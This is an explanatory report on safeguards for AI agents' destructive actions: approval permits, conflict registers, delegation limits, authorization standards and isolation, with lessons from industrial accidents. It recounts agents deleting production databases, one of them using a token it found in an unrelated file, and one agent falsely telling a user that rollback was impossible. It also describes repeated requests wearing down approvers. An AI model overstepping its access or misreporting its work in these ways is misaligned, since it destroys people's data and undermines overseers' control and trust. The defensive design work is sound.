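Suppose an agent working for a company's platform team is tidying the live customer database. It finds a column called "landline" that no application has read for 90 days, and asks to drop it, which would delete the column and the 12,000 phone numbers in it. The completed permit might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permit number | 1042 |
| Related permits | None open on the customers table |
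| Exact action | `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN landline RESTRICT` |
| Target | The landline column of the customers table in the live database, not the test copy |
| State approved against | Table layout version 318; 12,000 numbers in the column, with their digest; no application reads for 90 days; no saved query uses the column |
| Requester | Clean-up agent, session 51, acting for Hale, a platform engineer |
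| Approvers | Ibrahim, who owns the customer database, and Novak, a second engineer |
| Precautions | Copy of the column in separate storage, already test-loaded; the command gives up if it waits more than two seconds for the table |
| Rollback plan | Ibrahim's team recreates the column and reloads the numbers from the copy, in about ten minutes |
| Valid | Tuesday, 14.00 to 14.15 |
| Number of uses | One |
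| Closing check | The column is gone and every other column is present; a test customer can be created, changed and found; application errors do not rise for ten minutes |

The permit contains the command itself because a description such as "remove unused column" would fit several commands. The word RESTRICT makes the database reject the command if a saved query depends on the column. If the command used CASCADE instead, the database would delete the query too.

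The state is the hardest field to fill in. Listing too little can let an important change go unnoticed, while listing too much makes the permit out of date before anyone can use it. The example leaves out the number of customers because new ones sign up every few minutes and don't affect the decision. UT Austin sets its students a similar problem, in which an agent is ready to publish grades for 120 students and one score changes after the approval. If the permit recorded only the number of students, it would still match because that number hasn't changed, so it would need to record something like a digest of the score file for the change to show.

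Two people approve this permit because the action is destructive. UT Austin recommends two approvers for such actions, or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards.

### From proposal to receipt

The agent first *prepares* the command without running it. It sends the command to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that holds the database credentials. The gateway checks that the request is complete, that the column exists and that this agent may request such a change, so that nobody spends time reviewing an impossible or forbidden request. Preparation makes the agent identify its targets before it acts, while someone can still review them.

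The gateway then computes a *digest* of the permit, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. A common method, SHA-256, reduces a text of any length to 64 characters, and changing "landline" to "mobile" would produce a completely different digest. The gateway must always write the fields in the same order and format, or two identical permits could have different digests. Software can use the digest to detect any later edit to the command, target or expiry time.

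Next, each approver reads the permit on a page that the gateway builds, and signs the digest. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built a gateway like this, where the approver's phone signs with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device. The agent cannot produce the signature, and a signature for one command cannot be used for another. They proved these properties mathematically, assuming that the approver decides from the gateway's description, that only the approver can register a key, and that the page shows the same permit the phone is signing. The last assumption matters because the phone does not display what it signs. The gateway's processing took a few milliseconds per step, so almost all the delay comes from the approvers.

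Just before execution, the gateway rechecks the state listed in the permit to catch any changes since the approval. It then executes its own stored copy of the command once. If the agent sends different details at this point, the gateway refuses.

Limiting a permit to one use is difficult when the connection fails after the gateway sends the command but before the database replies, because the gateway has no confirmation that the command ran. If the gateway marks the permit as used only after a reply, it might run the command twice. It should mark the permit as used before sending the command and, if no reply comes, inspect the database before anyone issues a new permit. Repeating a payment command could send the money twice, although a second attempt to drop a column would only fail.

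Finally, the gateway *records* the result in a receipt. UT Austin's version contains the predicted effects, the approvers' identities, the outcome of the recheck, the credential used and the effects observed afterwards. An investigator can then compare what the approvers agreed to with what happened, without relying on the agent's account.

Many frameworks for building agents lack some of these steps. Kodathala and colleagues found that an action could change after it was approved in four of the eight approval mechanisms they could test for this. In five frameworks, an approved action ran a second time if someone restored the program to an earlier saved state. Pausing for approval does not provide the missing checks, but developers can add them.

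### When something changes after approval

A *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem occurs when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. For an agent's permit, either the action or the system can change after the check.

A web page could swap the payee after the user has clicked "approve" but before the browser sends the payment. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a defence that compares the approved values with those leaving the browser, which works however the page made the change. The comparison ignores differences in spacing and capital letters, but if the payee or amount differs, it stops the payment and brings up a new request.

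A digest offers no protection when the command stays the same but the database changes. Suppose Ibrahim and Novak sign at 14.04, and at 14.06 a colleague switches on an old import form that writes to the landline column. The gateway rechecks, finds 12,001 numbers instead of 12,000, and stops. UT Austin recommends that the gateway then return the reason, the current state and a draft of a new permit, and that it never extend the old approval to cover the changed state. If no approver is available, the action waits.

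A short gap remains between the recheck and the command. Some databases, such as PostgreSQL, can close it by locking the table, repeating the checks and dropping the column in a single transaction, which either completes in full or has no effect. Most outside services don't offer such a lock, so an agent that checks a hotel's price and then books a room may pay a different price, unless the hotel accepts the booking only at the price the agent checked.

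Another approach is to put the recheck in the agent's instructions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses a second model to rewrite the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state immediately before acting, or checks and acts in one step. The rewrite must preserve the user's intent. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining such rewriting with monitoring and merged tools reduced the share of agent runs with this flaw from 12% to 8%. That one-third reduction is worthwhile but not enough for a customer database, where the gateway can make the recheck compulsory.

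### A suspended permit on the same table

Now suppose the sales team's agent already holds permit 1039, for copying the landline numbers into a new contacts system. Its session ended on Monday with 9,000 of the 12,000 copied, and the permit is suspended. The agent reads from a replica, a synchronized copy that reduces the load on the live database, so the live database's log shows no recent reads.

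If the gateway misses permit 1039, the recheck of permit 1042 still passes because everything else on that permit is accurate. The gateway drops the column, and the replica drops it moments later. When the sales agent resumes on Wednesday, it can't copy the remaining 3,000 numbers because the column is gone. The platform team has a saved copy, but it helps only if someone in sales notices the missing numbers and knows whom to ask.

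The night shift on Piper Alpha could not tell from the pump's permit that a job on the pump's safety valve had been suspended. A register of open permits solves this problem, but only if people and software can search it by the equipment or resource at risk.

| Permit | Team | Resource | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1039 | Sales | Customers table, landline column | Suspended |
| 1042 | Platform | Customers table, landline column | Requested |

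A register keyed by team stores these permits separately, so when the gateway looks up the platform team's open permits, it finds only 1042 and detects no conflict. A register keyed by resource stores both under the customers table. When the gateway looks up that table, it finds 1039 and holds the new permit until the sales team has finished or agreed to the deletion. The suspended permit must stay in the register, because a register that listed only active jobs would miss the conflict under either key.

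If permit 1039 named the replica, or the whole table instead of one column, a text search for the live column would miss it. The register therefore needs a map showing that the table contains the column and that the replica depends on the live database. Piper Alpha's pigeonholes were sorted by location, which separated the permit for a pump from the permit for its valve. An incomplete map can likewise cause the search to miss a related permit.

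Two agents might also search at the same moment, find no conflict and both proceed. To prevent this, the register must search and reserve the resource in one indivisible step. Wei and Xiong prove that such *atomic reservations* keep agents within a shared limit even when they act at the same time. Two jobs that only read the table can still run together, but a job that deletes part of it should have exclusive access to that part.

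The register can reveal a conflicting job that nobody involved in the new permit knew about. The recheck would miss that job because it covers only changes that someone thought to list on the permit.

### Suspension and handover

An agent's session can end because the program crashes, the user closes a laptop or the work reaches a time limit. If the agent has not started on a single-step permit, the permit can expire, but if it is halfway through a longer job, the permit should be suspended.

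When an agent is suspended, it should lose its authority to act but keep its reservation on the resource. A system that always keeps or ends both together will mishandle one of them. For example, Claude Cowork kept a deletion permission active in an old session for weeks. Conversely, software that released everything when a session ended would have hidden the sales agent's half-finished copy.

As in industry, the suspended permit must also record the state the agent left the system in and how that affects other jobs. Permit 1039 might record that the agent has copied the first 9,000 numbers in order of customer number, that the new contacts system is incomplete, and that nobody may remove the landline column.

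Crashed agents could leave many reservations behind. Each permit could name an employee who gets a reminder and can release the reservation after checking the resource. This would be better than releasing reservations automatically after a few days, which would clear the register but recreate the danger on Piper Alpha, since the timer could run out before it was safe to drop the record of the job.

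If another agent takes over, it should start from the permit and a fresh inspection of the database, because the first agent's summary may be wrong or incomplete. The permit names the requester, so replacing the agent changes the digest and the approvers have to sign again.

The crew leader's signed statement that the crew understands the permit does not carry over well from industry to agents. A language model will readily produce such a statement, but the statement gives little assurance about what the model will do next, so the gateway has to enforce the conditions instead.

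### Delegation without wider authority

An agent may delegate parts of a job to subagents. For example, the clean-up agent might ask one to verify the saved copy of the landline numbers. That subagent needs permission to read the copy but not to drop the column, and its permission should expire no later than permit 1042.

Permissions that an agent can use several times need more care, because copying a limit to each subagent multiplies it, as when two purchasing agents may each buy one item. The agent has to divide the allowance instead. If the permit allows *N* uses, the agent has already made *u* of them, and subagent *i* receives *n*ᵢ, then:

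*u* + *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ ≤ *N*

The agent can keep any remainder or hand it out later. Subagents that delegate further must divide their own shares in the same way. Wei and Xiong formally prove that authority can only shrink along such a chain if the software applies the rule at every step.

Software must also determine whether one permission is narrower than another, which is simple for numbers but not for descriptions of access. For example, permission to write may include permission to read in one system but not in another. A company therefore needs a comparison rule for each kind of action. Where no rule exists, the safe choice is to ask for a new permit.

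Current protocols leave much of this to developers. A2A, a protocol that lets agents pass tasks to one another, gives each agent a signed card that establishes its identity. Wei and Xiong point out that the card does not limit the authority another agent passes to that agent.

### Hand-back

In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform ran a command that erased a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The deleted records covered about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. According to UT Austin, this happened on the ninth day of an 11-day project, after the user had repeatedly told the agent to freeze the code. The agent then told the user that rolling back was impossible, but a restore worked.

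If a user had believed the agent, they might have given up on the data. False reports of success are just as damaging, because people stop looking for a problem. The closing check therefore has to test the real system. In the column example, a separate program with read-only access confirms that the column is gone and the rest of the table is intact. The company's ordinary tests then create, change and find a trial customer. The gateway compares the results with the effects the permit predicted.

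If a check fails, the permit stays open, the table stays reserved and Ibrahim's team begins the rollback. If all the checks pass, the gateway withdraws any temporary access and Ibrahim accepts the table back. The register closes the permit and releases the table only after both are done. An agent's "task complete" message can start the hand-back but should not count as one of its two signatures.

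### OAuth, CIBA and payment mandates

Companies can build part of this on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account with another service without sharing a password. The program receives a token that has a *scope*, such as permission to read a profile, and usually expires after a set time. A short-lived token limits how long a mistake can continue, but until it expires, the agent can normally reuse it for any action within the scope.

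*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, extends OAuth with structured fields that make requests more exact. For example, a program can ask to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant, or to read one folder and write to one file. The server shows these details to the user and attaches them to the token, and the service that receives the token must enforce them. The extension covers the action and target fields of a permit well, but it has no standard way to compare two requests, so each service has to define what counts as a narrower permission when an agent delegates.

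Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) moves the decision to another device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies how a program asks an identity service to contact the user. The program receives a token once the user approves on a phone. The request has an expiry time, and the program can redeem it only once. This suits agents that work while their users are elsewhere. But the message that the user sees is optional and should be short, because it was designed to show that the request on the phone belongs to the one on the other device, not to describe the action fully.

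*Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, from the identity software vendor Auth0, illustrates the difference with an agent that uses CIBA to get approval for a stock purchase. The sample code requests a general trading scope, and the developer writes the approval message. A user who approves the purchase of ten shares may therefore give the agent a token that could also buy a thousand, unless the trading service adds its own checks. CIBA requests can carry the structured fields from Lodderstedt and colleagues, which would fix this if the trading service enforced them.

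Payments have the most complete scheme. European rules for online payments already require the customer's authentication code to be linked to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies a similar idea to shopping agents. The merchant signs a description of the purchase, and the user signs a *closed mandate* containing a digest of that description. The signing page must not rely on a language model. After checking the mandate, the merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts that can serve as evidence in a dispute.

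A user who will be away can sign an *open mandate* with conditions, and the agent later signs a closed mandate that meets them. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example in which an agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and then spends $199. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that allows the agent to finish. The agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one, which is meant to stop it from approving several purchases under one permission.

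| | OAuth token | CIBA approval | AP2 closed mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | A scope, or an exact action with the extension | A request, with an optional short message | One purchase and one payment |
| Expiry | Yes | Yes, for both the request and the token | Optional |
| Can the agent reuse it? | Usually, until it expires | The request no, the token usually | Not for a different purchase |
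| Recheck before execution | Token and scope | Token and scope | Digest of the purchase |
| Closing record | None in the standard | None in the standard | Signed receipts |

None of them checks whether the wider system has changed, keeps a register of conflicting jobs or tests the result. AP2 comes closest to a permit because a merchant can describe a purchase fully before the customer pays. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference software rejected every attempt they made to alter an approved payment, but a spending limit across several payments worked only if the developer kept track of earlier ones. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between shopping agents. Its developers have donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards and is continuing the work on AP2.

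A good specification also needs a sound implementation. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 study of 7,973 online servers that offer tools to agents. About 41% let anyone use their tools without proving who they were. All 119 servers that the researchers tested for OAuth had at least one flaw in how they identified users.

### When the permit itself is wrong

A gateway can carry out a permit exactly and still cause harm. Suppose an accountant runs a report every January that reads the landline column. The 90-day log would not show the report, the database would hold no saved query, and the closing check would pass on Tuesday afternoon. The report would fail weeks later. Longer logs help, but the company cannot list every possible use of a column, so it should keep the saved copy for at least a year, well beyond the end of the permit. It could also rename the column for a while before dropping it, so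 that a forgotten program fails while the data are still there.

Some jobs have targets that nobody can name in advance. For example, an agent asked to remove duplicate customer records must first find them. The company can issue two permits, one to search without changing anything and another to delete the records on the resulting list. This works when the list stays fixed long enough to review. An agent responding to a cyberattack may have to block addresses as they appear, so its permit needs conditions, such as a maximum number of addresses it may block and a list of addresses it may never block.

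Such conditional permits increase the effect of both careful and careless approvals. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attack in which an agent tries to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient. When a fairly attentive approver could allow similar actions in advance, the attack's success rate fell from 20% to zero, because the gateway automatically blocked unfamiliar recipients. With an approver who often agreed without reading, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

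The most awkward limit is that the agent usually drafts the request. It chooses which command to propose, and may also describe the command and suggest which conditions matter. The gateway can at least write the description itself, based on the command. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, 15 language models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% of the same requests when they saw the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the gateway's description, though mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that looked suspicious.

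These approvers were models, so the result does not show how people would respond. A separate simulation used an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote. When the agent's explanation was on the screen, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with or without the gateway's description. When the explanation was removed, they succeeded 5% of the time. Hiding the explanation until the approver has read the rest has little downside.

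The list of conditions needs the same treatment. If the clean-up agent leaves out the check for saved queries, the gateway will recheck an incomplete list. The database's owner should therefore write a template for each kind of destructive change, and the gateway should fill in the values directly from the database. The agent could add conditions to the template but not remove any. The agent would still decide what to propose and when, so it could propose too much. In 45% to 60% of trials by Kodathala and colleagues, repeated requests eventually got through to the simulated human approver, even with limits on the number of requests.

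## How does isolation stop an action that nobody authorized?

Isolation prevents an agent from reaching a database except through the gateway that checks permits. Without it, an agent that finds a working password in a configuration file can skip the permit and send the command to the database itself.

Factories need the same protection when people work on machines. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) quotes a report on a worker who was cleaning the inside of an industrial mixer when a supervisor started it from a remote panel. The supervisor could not see the worker and assumed that a safety switch had disabled the mixer. Allowing only supervisors to start the mixer would not have saved the worker, but a lock on its power supply would have.

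### Locks and tags

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, sets rules for isolating machines during maintenance in *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147. The rule took effect in January 1990 and covers manufacturing and many other industries, but not construction or agriculture. It describes two methods. In *lockout*, a worker cuts off the energy with a device such as a circuit breaker or valve, then fits a lock that holds the device in the safe position. In *tagout*, the worker hangs a warning tag on the device instead of locking it. A push button does not count as an isolating device because it only sends a signal to the machine's controls, and another signal could restart the machine.

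The order of the steps matters. Workers find out what kinds of energy the machine uses, shut it down, operate every isolating device and attach their locks. They then release any stored energy, such as pressure in a pipe or a heavy part held in the air. Before starting work, they test that the energy is gone, for example by pressing the start button.

Each lock identifies the worker who fitted it, and normally only that worker may remove it. When a crew shares a machine, the keys to the isolating locks can go into a box, and each member puts a personal lock on the box. Nobody can restart the machine until the last member has finished.

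A valve can leak even when it is locked shut, so isolating a pipe takes more than a lock. Brazier's *Degrees of Separation*, an engineer's guide to isolating process plant, describes methods ranging from a single closed valve to complete separation with a blanking plate (a spade) or a removed section of pipe. Double block and bleed, an intermediate method, uses two closed valves with a vent between them. If the first valve leaks, the fluid escapes through the vent, where operators can detect it, instead of building up pressure against the second valve. The vent also lets operators prove that a valve holds before the crew opens the pipe. Brazier finds that companies often don't fully meet the requirement for this proof, even though the industry itself proposed it. Pump A on Piper Alpha had neither a spade nor double block and bleed.

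Unlike a lock, a tag can't stop people from acting. OSHA requires employers who use tags to teach workers that tags provide no physical restraint and "may evoke a false sense of security". If a device can take a lock, the employer must use one, unless it can show that a tag plus an extra measure, such as removing a valve's handle, is equally safe.

### Does lockout save lives?

OSHA introduced the rule in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989) and predicted that it would prevent about 122 deaths a year. Its later review, *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2000), credited the rule with reducing deaths from unexpected machine movement by 20% to 55% in the car and steel industries.

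Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy*, found no such benefit. The rate of machinery deaths in manufacturing barely changed in the 1980s, then fell by 4.6% a year from 1990 to 2001. But it fell by 4.5% a year in construction too, where the rule did not apply. After adjusting for changes in the economy and the workforce, they estimated that the rule made almost no difference. They also criticized the studies behind OSHA's figures. The car study counted only deaths after the rule took effect, and the steel study reported only the share of all deaths that involved lockout.

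This is the stronger evidence because it includes a comparison with construction, although the study had only a 50% to 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as OSHA expected. The study also tested the effect of the regulation rather than of lockout itself. Bulzacchelli and colleagues suggest that some employers already used lockout before 1990 and that many others ignored the rule afterwards.

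Their 2008 study of 592 fatal accidents supports the second explanation. Workers definitely had not attempted lockout in 58.8% of the accidents, and probably had not in another 9.3%. An attempt failed through human error in 5.2%, and only seven accidents (1.2%) happened despite energy controls. The reports on the rest were unclear, and without them the share in which workers definitely or probably had not attempted lockout rises to about 91%. The share in which they definitely had not was nearly the same before and after 1990. These figures don't measure how often lockout works, since nobody counted the jobs that workers completed safely under it, but they suggest that the usual problem is workers not attempting lockout rather than lockout failing.

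Workers often left the lock off for practical reasons. In a government survey that OSHA cites, 653 of 833 people injured while servicing equipment had worked on it while it was running. Their most common reasons were that shutting it down would take too long or slow production.

Failed isolations are still among the main causes of oil and gas leaks on British installations in the North Sea, according to HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025). An HSE inspector quoted in CIR Magazine's *HSE warning over offshore process isolation failures* blames people who do not follow the procedures. But HSE's inspections also found drawings that did not match the pipework, and a crew that follows such a drawing carefully may isolate the wrong pipe.

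A machine has to run most of the time, so someone must remember to lock it for each job. An agent's access to a live database can stay closed most of the time, so if someone forgets to open it, the database remains protected.

### Which barriers around an agent are locks?

A barrier is a lock if it makes the action fail and the agent cannot remove it. By this test, an instruction in a prompt is a tag, however firm its wording.

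| Barrier | Lock or tag? | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | Tag | The model misreads or disregards it |
| Sandbox | Lock on whatever lies outside it | Access that the user has opened, or settings the agent can edit |
| Network limits | Lock on destinations that are not permitted | A harmful request to a permitted destination |
| Read-only role | Lock on changes, but not on copying data | A second credential with more access |
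| Credential withheld until a permit is issued | Lock until then | Another copy of the credential within the agent's reach |
| Separate test and production systems | Lock if each rejects the other's credentials, tag if only the names differ | One credential that works on both |
| Backups beyond the agent's reach | Lock on the copy, but not on the original | An account that controls both |

Unlike warning tags, approval prompts and automated reviewers hold an action back until it is approved. But the people and models who review these actions sometimes approve ones they should not.

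A setting that the agent can change does not isolate it, just as a push button does not count as an energy-isolating device under OSHA's rules. If the file that turns off network access is in the agent's own workspace, the agent can turn network access back on, so the control has to be kept somewhere the agent cannot write.

The equivalent of stored energy is authority that remains after someone has closed the main route. An agent may still have a valid token from an earlier task, or a deletion may be waiting in a queue. Whoever isolates the system has to revoke the token and cancel the queued job. They should then test the isolation by trying a forbidden action on a dummy database with the agent's own credentials. A refusal shows that the barrier works for that action and that credential.

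Isolation can also disable a safeguard. Brazier describes equipment whose relief valve has to be isolated before work starts, but should stay available for as long as possible because it protects against excess pressure. Cutting an agent's network access could similarly stop the log of its actions, so the log needs a separate connection.

Permits and isolation also have to work together. Barrett and Scott found that sites often ran lockout separately from permits, sometimes without cross-references between the two. A company that issues permits in one system and credentials in another could leave a credential active after its permit has closed.

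### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway's programming interface (API). The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

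When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can produce a plausible explanation after any event. But it does show that the agent had received written rules, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concluded that prompts containing such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

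Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says that nothing warned PocketOS it could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token has full authority. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a Railway engineer replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

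Both accounts agree that a token made for managing domains could delete a database. The narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. They restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions limits on what a token can do, but only for outside applications that a user connects. If PocketOS needed to manage its live service's domains, a token restricted to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

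The accounts of the backups differ partly because Crane wrote before the recovery. Crane reported that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were lost with it, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. That Saturday, car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so PocketOS spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

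Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the recovery took 30 minutes once the chief executive was involved. Crane had earlier complained about the 30 hours before that. It is unclear whether the ordinary backups were destroyed or only hidden. Either way, the agent could not reach the off-site copy, but PocketOS needed Railway's help to restore it.

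### Which isolation would have stopped it?

The most direct protection would have been to keep the production token off the agent's machine. Without a token, the agent could not have deleted anything through Railway's API. A sandbox that hid unrelated files would also have worked. Restricting only writes would not have helped, because the agent just had to read the token.

Other barriers would have been less certain to stop the deletion. Blocking network access would have stopped the request, but a task that involves Railway may need to connect to it. Separate accounts for staging and production would have helped only if the agent could not find the production account's token. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion wherever PocketOS stored the token.

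A delay would have made the deletion recoverable. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to the backups. The delay might not have kept the rental firms' bookings online, but it prevents an agent from immediately making a deletion permanent, as long as the agent cannot cancel the delay. An independent backup under PocketOS's control would have limited the loss to the data added since the last copy.

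Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on the user's machine. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS bypassed the routes that Railway had designed for safety, and another agent with a command line could do the same if it found an old token.

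The problem also occurs outside Cursor. Anthropic recorded internal incidents in which its own agents tried to alter the structure of a production database and uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster.

### Agents without write access at Microsoft

Microsoft had access controls in place from the start. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) describe eight months in which more than 20 agents helped run the networks of hundreds of data centres. One wrong setting on a network device can lead to a regional outage. Every request passes through five layers of permission, any of which can refuse it.

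| Layer | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the requester may use the system at all | Membership of a security group |
| Tool | Which services the agent may use | The network map, but not the service that connects to devices |
| Function | Which operations it may perform | Reading a device's details, but not changing its settings |
| Parameter | Which values it may enter | No environment whose name begins with "prod" |
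| Context | When and how widely it may act | Only during an active incident, and on at most ten devices |

An agent's access is also limited to what the person who delegated the task may do, which guards against the confused deputy problem.

Agents can read core network systems but not write to them, and they cannot connect directly to devices. The paper's access table does allow them to change certain monitoring and software development systems, subject to each tool's rules.

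When an agent finds a fault that requires a change to the core network, it passes the job to a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. For example, an agent that diagnoses a faulty connection might request a playbook that moves traffic to another route and restarts the port. The agent can choose the playbook but cannot add a step to it. The riskiest changes need multi-party approval, and agents cannot start that approval process.

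Malik and colleagues report that the system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to exceed an agent's access. They recorded no unauthorized writes, and the system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. They also found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, often because the model had invented an ability it did not have. This is good evidence for refusing by default, because a system that relied on agents to stay within their role would have failed regularly.

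The absence of unauthorized writes follows partly from the design, since an agent with no write access to a router cannot change it, however badly the agent behaves. That is a good reason to copy the design, but the result shows little about how the agents would behave with more access. Malik and colleagues also built the system they evaluated, and they did not compare it with another.

The paper also does not test whether the agents chose suitable playbooks. If an agent asked to restart a healthy device instead of the faulty one, the playbook would carry out an authorized write, and the count of unauthorized writes would stay at zero. The limit of ten devices could contain such a mistake but not prevent it. With 1,474 playbook runs in the measurement period, even a 1% error rate would mean about 15 wrong choices. An independent engineer could review a sample of the runs to estimate the actual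 number.

### What isolation costs

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that uses the network or the rest of the machine needs an opening in the sandbox. At Microsoft, a typical team took 2.1 days to bring its tools into the system. The system's rules match patterns of text, which cannot express every condition an engineer might want. An agent also needs the person who delegated the task to have an active session, which makes faults at night harder to handle.

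Lost usefulness is harder to measure. At 450 agent operations a day, a false refusal rate of 0.3% means one or two false refusals a day. But Microsoft's agents do not see the tools they may not use, so this rate does not include useful repairs they never attempted.

Playbooks recover some of this usefulness. An agent can use one to start a common repair within minutes, without the general write access that would let it make other changes. Playbooks resemble the written procedures that Riley and Weyman recommended for routine maintenance. But engineers have to write one for each kind of repair, and an unfamiliar fault still has to wait for a person.

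People are also tempted to remove inconvenient barriers. The injured workers in OSHA's survey often left machines running to save time, and many users of coding agents turn off the agents' checks for much the same reason. Making legitimate access quicker should reduce the temptation. In the fourth month, Microsoft let the team responsible for each tool write its own rules, within limits that the central platform enforced, and the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. Engineers then had less reason to give an agent a broad token, although the paper does not measure whether they did so less often.

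Emergencies sometimes require people to open a barrier quickly. OSHA allows an employer to remove an absent worker's lock, but only after confirming that the worker has left the site and making every reasonable effort to contact them. The employer must make sure the worker knows about the removal before they return to work. Microsoft reserves direct access to its network devices for human operators in emergencies. A company could combine the two practices by requiring a named person to open the barrier, tell the system's owner and confirm afterwards that the barrier is closed. Agents should not be able to use emergency access, since that would let them open the other barriers.

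## When must a change to an agent or its surroundings be reviewed?

Permits and isolation both depend on facts that can change after someone checks them. A new tool may give an agent a way around a barrier, and a new model may react differently to the same instructions. The process industries address this through management of change, which requires a review of any alteration to a plant, procedure or system before anyone uses it. The practice owes much to an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England, on 1 June 1974.

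### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

The Flixborough works processed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of linked reactors, and staff found a leaking crack in the fifth. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts that managers decided the next day to remove the reactor and bridge the gap with a temporary bypass pipe, without knowing why the crack had formed. According to HSE, staff made only limited calculations and produced no drawing. They confirmed that the pipe could withstand the plant's normal pressure, but AIChE's *Flixborough Case History* notes that they did not consider the bending and thrust that its dogleg shape would cause. Somebody proposed supports that might have held the pipe in place, but the crew left only a few scaffold poles underneath.

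The bypass held for a few weeks and then failed. The escaping cyclohexane exploded and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room.

The official inquiry concluded that the most probable cause was "a modification which destroyed its integrity". An industrial chemist later suggested that water had mixed with the hot cyclohexane and vaporised, suddenly raising the pressure. A study HSE commissioned in 2000 confirmed that such a pressure rise can happen, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*. The two explanations are compatible, because the surge would have acted on a pipe that nobody had properly designed.

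Besides the pipe, nobody had examined two other changes, which did not look like engineering projects. Workers had earlier sprayed cooling water on the reactor to deal with a small leak. An additive had made the water rich in nitrates, which cracked the steel. The works manager's post was also vacant, which left the remaining staff with extra work. Mundy doubts that just any review would have caught the danger in the water, since it might have taken both a chemist who knew about the additive and an engineer who knew about corrosion.

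### What the American rule requires

OSHA's rule for plants with highly hazardous chemicals dates from 1992. Its paragraph on change, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), is in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, part of the federal government's online edition of its regulations. Before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must address five matters:

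- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any changes it requires to operating procedures;
- how long it will last;
- who has to authorize it.

The employer must also train the affected workers before the changed part of the plant starts up, and update the written information about the process. If the change is large enough to alter that information, another review before startup must confirm that the new equipment matches its design.

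The rule exempts a *replacement in kind*, which it defines as a replacement that "satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn valve for another that meets the same specification needs no review, but fitting one made of a better alloy does, because improvements also count as changes.

The rule also requires review of temporary changes. The guidance attached to it says that such changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and tells employers to set and monitor a time limit and restore the original condition afterwards. It counts revisions to computer programs as changes. It lets operators adjust temperatures and pressures within established limits, and requires a review only for going outside them. For a minor change that everyone understands, a checklist and one authorized person may be enough.

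### Piper Alpha's gas plant

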